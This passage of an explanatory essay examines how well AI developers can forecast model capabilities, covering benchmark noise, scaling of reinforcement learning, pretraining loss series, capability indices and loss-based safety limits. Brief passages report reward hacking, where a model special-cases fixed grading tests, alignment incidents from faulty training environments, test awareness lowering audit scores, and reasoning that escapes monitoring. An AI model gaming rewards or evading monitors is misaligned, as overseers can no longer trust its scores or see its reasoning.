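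As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. But most scaling studies train only one model of each size. Such a study might have trained a network that failed at one size and one that succeeded at the next, and so found a sudden jump. With other random starts, the same procedure would show a smooth rise. The split between networks that succeeded and those that failed also didn't come from strict scoring, since the two groups remained when the team used the loss on each answer's hardest token. There was, however, an abrupt change at a minimum size, below which no network succeeded. In one series of tests, that minimum was three layers.

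Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team approximated it by taking a trained 500-million-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series, resetting its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and training it further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Across 80 repetitions, the results again formed two groups. Some versions scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. A model three times as large reached at least about 25% every time.

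Resetting two layers of a finished model only roughly approximates pretraining from scratch, and the experiment does not show how much chance matters in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. If chance does matter at that scale, a developer who trains the large model once could at best forecast the probability that it will have the ability, and would have to repeat the small runs many times to estimate that probability.

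### Noisy scores and uninformative small models

Even a steadily improving ability is hard to extrapolate if the measurements are poor. A model that guesses on 200 questions with four options each will typically score about three points above or below 25%, so its score is hard to distinguish from that of a model that has begun to learn and has a true accuracy of 27%. If three of a team's five small models are in this range, only two are left to determine the curve. A formula with two free constants will usually fit both points exactly, even if it is the wrong formula.

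Scores also vary from one moment of training to the next. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), most of them at Ai2, found in *Signal and Noise* that the ARC-Challenge scores of models with a billion parameters varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 saved copies. They also used a series of small models to forecast the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters on 30 tasks. Forecast errors were larger on tasks with noisier scores. The correlation was 0.65, so noise statistically accounted for about 43% of the variation in error between tasks.

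Heineman and colleagues improved the forecasts on 20 of the 30 tasks by averaging the results of each small model's last few checkpoints. They also tried replacing the score with the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length. The errors in the table are percentages of the large model's actual result.

| Benchmark | Error in forecasting the score | Error in forecasting the loss on correct answers |
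|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 7.6% | 27.8% |

The loss was easier to forecast than the score on 73% of the benchmarks. The small models' losses also ranked training datasets more reliably than their scores did, so loss is useful to a developer choosing between two datasets. It is less useful to a developer who wants to know how many problems the model will solve, and Wei's objection applies again in that case.

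The team also ranked training datasets better after dropping unreliable questions from MMLU, keeping only 16 of its 57 subjects. One possible reason is that some subjects have many wrong answer keys. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were among the 20 least informative, compared with about seven expected by chance.

### How often scores follow a regular trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common these difficulties are, using 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether each task's score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the pretraining loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) did. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

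Developers may be able to forecast more than the 39% of tasks that Lourie and colleagues classed as regular. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as irregular if an S-shaped curve fitted it better than a straight line, because such curves are hard to extrapolate, but Meta used an S-shaped curve in its ARC-Challenge forecast. The share could also be lower than 39%, because the curves were fitted to finished models and some of the 18 regular tasks might have failed a real forecast.

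Other researchers have reported much better results, partly because they chose different tasks. Gadre and colleagues found a clear trend in the same data when they averaged over many tasks, but they had trouble predicting individual ones. If 46 forecasts each miss by about five points and their errors are unrelated, the average misses by only about 0.7 because the errors mostly cancel. Errors that all go in the same direction do not cancel. The average can therefore be predictable when most of the individual tasks are not, so predicting it is little help to a developer worried about one dangerous ability.

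Forecasters have also tended to exclude the cases that Lourie and colleagues count as failures. OpenAI, Apple and ByteDance all left out questions or small models that would have made their fits unreliable. This is sensible, but the resulting low errors apply to tasks on which small models already make progress, and Gadre's study included many tasks on which they do not.

Small differences in procedure can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a later study by Ai2 researchers on some of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in the later study. Among other differences, Gadre's version of the test offered fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the later study showed no trend, apparently because its models were too similar in loss.

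The text used to measure the loss matters too. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise every team to check that a trend exists in its own models before relying on it. They add that the problem may be temporary. They point out that training neural networks was once notoriously hard and became routine as researchers learned how to build and optimise them.

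## What reinforcement learning adds after pretraining

Most of the forecasts described so far cover only pretraining. Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning (RL) begins, so even a perfect forecast of that loss leaves out whatever RL adds.

The amount of RL compute varies widely between models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) on RL for its model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of what it used for pretraining. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3.

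### Equal losses and unequal scores

In the 4 December 2026 post that published Anthropic's losses, Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from a detailed account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
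|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's losses look much higher than Anthropic's only because each company uses its own text and units. Comparisons within each company are still informative. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3, although its loss was lower by 0.026, which is more than a year of progress at OpenAI's pace until early 2026. Anthropic's three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with almost no change in loss.

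RL probably explains most of these gains, but the table does not separate its effect from that of the rest of post-training, which also leaves the pretraining loss unchanged. RL trained o1 and o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so they also use more computation per question than GPT-4o. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one, so comparisons between the two companies' models are less reliable than comparisons among one company's models.

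### What an index point measures

Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The index places models on a single scale so that researchers can compare them over time, even after older benchmarks have become too easy. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version combines public and internal benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method also used in school examinations. The method uses all the available scores to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, on the same scale. Researchers can therefore compare two models that have not taken all the same tests.

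In its usual form, item response theory assumes that

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(M − D)))

where M is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose that s is 0.1 (an invented value). On a benchmark of difficulty 140, GPT-4o's 127 points correspond to an expected score of 21%, and o3's 149 points to 71%. On a benchmark of difficulty 180, the same two models would score 0.5% and 4.3%. Each extra point multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 1.1 on both benchmarks, but the change in the score itself depends on how hard the benchmark is.

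A point is therefore a statistical unit and a poor measure of how much more useful a model has become. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. If so, nobody can tell whether capability grew more from GPT-4o to o1 than from o1 to o3, although the index rose 15.5 points in the first step and 6.5 in the second. The objection matters less for ranking GPT-4.5 below o3, which requires only the order of the two models. But even the order depends on the choice of benchmarks, and an index with less mathematics and code might rank them differently.

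Anthropic estimates that the scores of its best models rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 19 months of progress.

Extending the index's own trend without considering the loss would have gone wrong in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April of that year, around the time reasoning models appeared and the leading laboratories turned to RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence that three of four capability measures accelerated and attributes this to reasoning models.

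The timing also differed between companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a late addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), points out that OpenAI accounted for almost all of the 2024 acceleration. Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects this was because Anthropic began large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI, though many people attribute it to coding agents that speed up AI development. If nostalgebraist is right, a forecaster would have needed to know each company's plans for RL as well as its past scores.

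### Loss as a forecast and as a limit

Kaplan still regards loss as an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Data on Anthropic's recent models support this. 机器之心 gives the loss and index score for seven of them from June to November 2026, including three unreleased ones. The losses run from 0.250 down to 0.225 and the scores from 169.9 up to 186.3. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is an internal model from August, which scored 1.6 points less than Claude Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss (0.238 against 0.243).

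This regularity is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic was presumably improving its post-training over the same months, and the scores reflect both kinds of progress. The relation between loss and the index has not been stable at OpenAI. According to 机器之心, Cotra and Denain found that the index did not speed up to match when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Developers need the upper bound when they plan safeguards.

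Pachocki proposed basing safety limits on loss. One advantage is that a laboratory can measure loss before RL makes the model more capable. Kaplan's post lists three drawbacks, which 机器之心 describes in detail. The most direct is that a limit on loss does not cover gains from RL. For example, a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or train partly on a different objective, and RL could still produce an equally strong final model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, but to get a lower score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give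 the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its loss on real text containing a Z would be infinite, because it gives that text a probability of zero and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. An auditor would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

The remaining drawback is that a laboratory that is not allowed to improve its base model has an incentive to apply much more RL to a small one, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. As evidence, the post gives scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. The scores, where lower is better, fall from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which may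 explain its lower score.

OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges this but replies that monitor models can improve along with the models they monitor.

Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project support a limit on loss as part of a wider agreement. But they think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a developer's most consequential forecast would be about the effect of RL on a base model whose pretraining loss is already known.

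### An S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues, at Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether RL follows a predictable curve. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. At each step, the model received 48 problems and wrote 16 solutions to each. A program checked the final answers and gave a reward of 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one.

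The training program then compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is −0.5, so the correct ones are 1.5 above it and the incorrect ones 0.5 below. The program adjusts the model to make the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The base model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before this kind of RL can improve its performance on that problem.

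Every 100 steps, the team measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 problems it had kept out of training. It described the results with the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on RL and R is the pass rate. R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the curve is S-shaped.

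The table applies the formula to two invented recipes. Both start at 20% with B = 1. The "quick" recipe has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain at 2,000 GPU-hours. The "slow" recipe has a ceiling of 65% and reaches half its gain at 6,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours of RL | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.0% | 31.3% |
| 4,000 | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| 8,000 | 44.0% | 45.7% |
| 50,000 | 48.8% | 60.2% |
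| 100,000 | 49.4% | 62.5% |

A team that compared the two recipes at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one for a long run. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this, in which larger batches and longer chains of reasoning slowed the model's early progress but raised its ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Other choices, such as how to average the training signal over solutions, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The researchers combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL.

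### How well the curve predicted longer runs

For the main test, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model with ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the pass rate rises too quickly there for the formula. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the actual curve levelled off near 0.65. Three shorter runs with identical settings gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way, so the prediction error was within the variation between runs. The team also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and extended a curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. In the graphs, both extended curves closely match the actual results.

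However, the extrapolation factor was only 2 in the first case and about 2.8 in the second, compared with at least 10,000 for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. The forecast for 100,000 GPU-hours also used data from the first half of the same run. The team used 80 chips for a single run, so 100,000 GPU-hours would take about 52 days and the data for the forecast would have been complete after about 26. By then a model is often close to the best score it will reach. In the invented example, the slow recipe gains only 2.3 points between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, so a prediction of no further progress would have been nearly right.

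The choice of formula still mattered. When the team fitted a power law to the same half of the run, they got a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that ceiling to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times. The two formulas are almost identical far above C_mid, so the S-shaped curve did better because it fits the earlier part of the run more closely. The team chose it partly because it worked well in these experiments, so the comparison is a backtest.

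Any such forecast requires stable training. The team's first recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the model's solutions became so long that the program had to cut off more than 10% of them. A curve fitted to the first 2,000 GPU-hours would have shown steady progress and no sign of the breakdown.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that most developers never train long enough to see the curve flatten. It compares the S-shaped formula with a simpler one, in which each doubling of RL compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. Both formulas fitted the observed results almost perfectly and reliably predicted mathematics scores at up to twice the compute used in the fit. They were less reliable on coding and planning tasks, where training was noisier.

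A test at twice the compute barely distinguishes the two formulas. In the invented example, the slow recipe gains 7.7 points between 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours. Adding another 7.7 points for the next doubling gives 53.4% at 16,000 GPU-hours, while the S-shaped curve gives 52.7%. Adding 7.7 points per doubling up to 100,000 GPU-hours gives 74%, more than 11 points too high. To forecast a run ten times longer than any before it, a developer has to know whether a ceiling is near, and early results contain little information about that.

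The ceiling also depends on the base model. Llama 4 Scout surpassed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute, and its ceiling was much higher. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a formula relating RL results to pretraining compute, model size and RL data. Without one, a developer cannot turn a forecast of pretraining loss into a forecast of the finished model's performance. Even an exact prediction of GPT-4o's loss would not by itself have let OpenAI predict o3's score.

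### New environments, flawed rewards and untrained tasks

Each of these curves holds for one model and one fixed set of training problems, but the leading developers keep adding problems to theirs. An RL environment consists of tasks, the tools the model may use and a program that grades the results. Anthropic uses thousands of environments, according to 机器之心. Each new environment has its own starting pass rate and ceiling, which the developer learns mainly by training on it. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together and found that each subject followed its own predictable curve. That is encouraging, but a program can easily check answers in both subjects.

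The team left agents, which work through a task in many steps, to future research. Their performance is likely to be harder to forecast, because an agent may take hundreds of actions before it receives any reward and a developer can run fewer attempts. The closest published test is the set of planning tasks in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, where forecasts were already less dependable at twice the compute.

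A developer can also forecast the reward correctly and still be wrong about the model's ability. Suppose an environment grades programs with five fixed tests. A model might learn to write programs that recognise those five inputs and return the expected outputs, without solving the general problem. Its pass rate could rise along a smooth S-shaped curve, and a forecaster could predict it to within a percentage point. Kaplan warns that intensive RL amplifies such flaws. If the reward in even one environment has a loophole, the model may learn a broader habit of seeking high scores, and 机器之心 reports that some of Anthropic's recent alignment incidents involved faulty environments. Developers can't detect this problem from a reward forecast, because exploiting the loophole counts as success.

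Even an accurate reward measures performance only on problems like those in training. Khatri and colleagues drew their 1,000 test problems from the same collection as the training problems. In general, the pass rate on these problems and scores on outside benchmarks rose together, but in runs with small batches, the pass rate kept rising after the benchmark scores had stopped improving. Larger batches avoided this. They did not try to predict how far the gains would carry over to other tasks, and most of what users ask of a finished model is not in any training environment.

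## Pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026

A forecast like OpenAI's for GPT-4's loss applies to an already planned run with a known recipe and amount of compute. Someone forecasting how good next year's models will be knows neither. Researchers may improve the recipe, which changes the scaling curve, and the company may buy more chips or fail to get a planned run working. Forecasters therefore often plot past models by date and extend the trend. This method assumes that recipes and compute will keep improving at their usual pace, which did not hold for OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

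### The losses OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all 13 models in the series on the same held-out text from its own codebase. The chart also shows an unreleased internal model. The table gives the main values from 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese account of the post. The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the correct next tokens.

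| Loss | Model or ability | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| Below 0.80 | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | A run of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki expects | About 50% |

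Pretraining loss dropped by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then hardly changed. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than GPT-4's, although almost three years separated the two models. GPT-4.5 was an exception, at 0.876. Losses began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2's loss was far lower than GPT-5.2's.

The series contains less information than 13 separate measurements would. GPT-4o and o1, for example, have the same loss, presumably because OpenAI built them on the same base model. The chart also dates each model by its release or evaluation, so if a company holds a model back, the improvement appears later than it happened.

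### How far off the old trend would have been

Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one bend to this series for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The line becomes about seven times as steep in February 2026, when the yearly fall goes from 0.022 to 0.156. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

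If a forecaster had extended the earlier line at the start of 2026, the forecast for mid-November, nine months after the bend, would have been too high by (0.156 − 0.022) × 0.75, or about 0.10. For a model with an actual loss of 0.76, the forecast would have been 0.86, an error of 13%. At the old rate, the loss would not have reached 0.76 until mid-2031. By comparison, Marin's registered forecasts for individual runs missed by less than 1%.

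This error is about four times the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5, so it is well outside the usual scatter between models. But the old trend was a poor basis for a forecast, because much of the decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by only about 0.008 in two years. A forecaster using only those two models would have expected almost no progress and missed by even more.

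Pretraining loss had also fallen rapidly before 2026, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That step took a year at most, so the loss fell at least half as fast as it did in the later decline. A trend over calendar time averages such steps with periods in which a company mostly reuses its existing base models.

### More compute or better algorithms

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that version, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better training recipes.

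The scaling formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute it would take to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 with an unchanged training recipe. This assumes that the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.16), using the exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit to other text. The estimate also depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible part before and after | Increase in compute needed |
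|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 and 0.46 | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 0.40 and 0.26 | 15 times |
| 0.65 | 0.25 and 0.11 | 170 times |

Developers' pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, or sixteenfold in two years. Larger training runs could therefore explain the whole fall in loss in the first two cases, but not in the third.

A company that knows the scaling curve of its old recipe can separate the gains from compute from the gains from better algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. According to its scaling curve, the 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model. Compute contributed a factor of 3 and better algorithms a factor of about 3.3.

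Some of that algorithmic gain may depend on the size of the run. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A team that measured the gain only in small runs and assumed it would stay the same would predict too high a loss for the large model. Davidson suggests measuring the gain at constant compute by running the 2026 recipe with the 2025 budget and comparing the result with the old curve. He asks companies to publish such data.

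### Delayed work and help from AI

The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that publicly known events explain most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and used compute it had previously been unable to exploit. Five or six months probably passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which left time to scale up further, since outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four months. gw does not claim certainty, but calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

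Delays at OpenAI would explain both the long flat period in its loss and the sudden fall. A comparison with Anthropic partly supports this explanation. Techkoll reports that METR, in an update to its analysis, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. But delays at OpenAI cannot explain any speedup at Anthropic.

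If delayed work was the main cause, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the rate since February. From GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice METR's earlier rate and about a quarter of its later one.

AI systems may also have sped up the research behind the new models. One researcher who worked on pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra said a key insight came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to 虎嗅网. Another said an idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested changes. In an internal study, OpenAI found that agents could complete 46% of tasks that would take a human researcher two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

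AI help is a better explanation for the later part of the fall than for its start, because the work behind the first improved models must have taken place before February, and even in March agents failed at more than three-quarters of these tasks. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on its capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It thinks AI probably caused much of the speedup but has no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The estimate includes gains from reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about pretraining.

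These explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly, but if AI is speeding up the research, the loss could keep falling at the 2026 rate or faster.

### Could the break be a measurement artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out text.

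The losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4o may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between the two models. The new tokenizer has a larger list of tokens, so it often needs fewer of them for the same text. A model that predicts the text equally well then has a higher loss per token, because the same total penalty is divided among fewer tokens. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code (an invented figure), GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.904 × 0.95, or about 0.86, on GPT-4's scale. The apparent improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.006.

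If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the chart understates progress between 2023 and 2024 and exaggerates the contrast with 2026. But a change in 2024 could not have produced the fall after February 2026. Only another change around that time could have done so, and there is no public evidence of one. The small amount of text is also an unlikely cause, because every model was evaluated on the same text, so any unusually hard passages would raise the loss of all the models.

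A change in the training data could have had a larger effect. OpenAI measures loss on code, so a model trained on more code could have a lower loss without being better at predicting other text. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that may bring future gains. Such a model would be better at predicting code, but its loss on code would be a poor guide to its general ability.

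### Why the capability indices show no matching break

Loss fell suddenly in 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor the METR Capability Index shows a corresponding jump. The Epoch index began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Pretraining loss measures only how well a model predicts each token, but models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens to work through a problem. The indices let models write as much as they need, so a model can score higher by making better use of long answers even if its base model has hardly changed. At OpenAI, the balance between progress in prediction and progress in using long answers may have shifted over time.

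This fits the gains that OpenAI's reasoning models made in 2024 and 2025 with almost no change in loss. It also fits the results on WeirdML, the one measure in Epoch AI's comparison on which progress did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, it has just a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change might not show up.

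However, this explanation requires something of a coincidence. Suppose the index rose at 14 points a year in 2025, with 2 from pretraining and 12 from better use of output tokens (the numbers are invented). If pretraining contributed 10 points a year in 2026, the contribution from output tokens must have dropped to about 4 for the total to stay on trend. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, or if the easiest gains from reasoning had run out, but neither is established.

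A direct test would compare models that have to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. If the explanation is right, their scores should have improved slowly in 2024 and 2025 and much faster in 2026. The note has less weight than a full METR study, because METR describes the pieces on its *Notes* page as rough research updates and speculation.

### Pachocki's thresholds and his forecast for 2027

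Pachocki links particular losses to particular abilities. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. 虎嗅网 reports that when the loss reached about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the company's internal chat. Pachocki published this threshold after the results were in, so it does not count as a successful forecast.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's release of 6 October, which contains results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation.

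More than 90% of the problems still had no result, so the model had not reached a point where open mathematics was easy. All-or-nothing scoring may also have made the change look more sudden than it was, because a proof with one missing step counts as a failure. The successes depended on reasoning for hours, which models learn to do largely through reinforcement learning. Another model with a loss of 0.76 but less reinforcement learning might solve far fewer problems.

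Pachocki places the next threshold at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where he expects further transformative abilities. The table shows when OpenAI would reach that range if its loss were 0.76 in late November 2026 and then fell at a constant rate.

| Assumed fall per year | Basis | Loss reaches 0.70 | Loss reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | METR's rate since February 2026 | April 2027 | May 2027 |
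| 0.04 | Average since GPT-4 | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| 0.022 | METR's rate until February 2026 | August 2029 | July 2030 |

The internal model on OpenAI's chart has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, which could bring all these dates forward.

If OpenAI keeps publishing losses on the same text, observers can check whether it reaches this range. They cannot check the more important part of the claim, because Pachocki does not specify the abilities. 虎嗅网 adds that nobody knows what they will be and that current tests may not cover them. Almost any impressive result from a model in that range could count as a success, and if none appeared, a defender could say that nobody had tested for the right ability. To make the claim testable, OpenAI would have to name tasks its current models fail and say how many of them a model at 0.70 should solve.

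Pachocki also expects that research on training algorithms could have its own burst of progress as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). He draws an analogy with mathematics, where solutions came in quick succession once the models were good enough. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, similarly argues that models are already intelligent enough to automate AI research, because he considers it intellectually much easier than the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026.

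The analogy is weakest where research depends on experiments. A computer can check a formal proof without training a model, but a new pretraining method has to work in large runs, and Davidson's example shows that a small run may reveal little about the method's value. Even if models propose good ideas much faster, a shortage of chips may delay testing them.

The forecast for 2027 has a date, but it can't be refuted because Pachocki says only that a burst "could" happen, and he gives no measure of what would count as one. He could use OpenAI's own loss series, for example by giving a probability that the loss on the same held-out code will fall by more than 0.156 during 2027. To show that better algorithms caused the drop, OpenAI would also have to publish the compute used to train each model.

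## Models that did better or worse than their developers expected

Pachocki's forecast for 2027 cannot be scored yet, but several finished models have already surprised their developers. In most of these cases, the developer published no numerical forecast to compare with the result. Outsiders have to infer its expectations from its papers, release schedule and staff comments to reporters, and these sources sometimes conflict.

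### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

OpenAI published Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law in January 2020 and its GPT-3 paper in May. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the earlier study, so the law served as a forecast of its loss. The forecast was good, since according to the GPT-3 paper, the loss followed a power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with small deviations.

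GPT-3 was surprisingly good at picking up a task from its prompt. Given a few English words with their French translations and then a new English word, it would often translate the new word, although no further training had prepared it for the task. Its developers had partly expected this. They wrote that they trained GPT-3 to test whether this kind of learning improves with model size. But they published this hypothesis in the same paper as the results, and they didn't predict how large the improvement would be.

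OpenAI could not have predicted the size of the improvement from its smaller models either. Given a few solved examples, the 13-billion-parameter version answered fewer than 10% of three-digit additions correctly, while the full model, with about 14 times the compute, answered about 80%. OpenAI's forecast of the loss held, but it had only a general expectation of how lower loss would affect abilities.

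### GPT-4.5 and the predictable loss

OpenAI started work on GPT-4.5 about two years before releasing it in February 2025, aiming to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Members of the team discussed the project on video that April. Deciphr AI's machine-generated summary, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, and Glenn Lockwood's notes, *GPT-4.5*, both quote the discussion at length. Knowing how the model turned out may have affected the team's memory of what it had expected.

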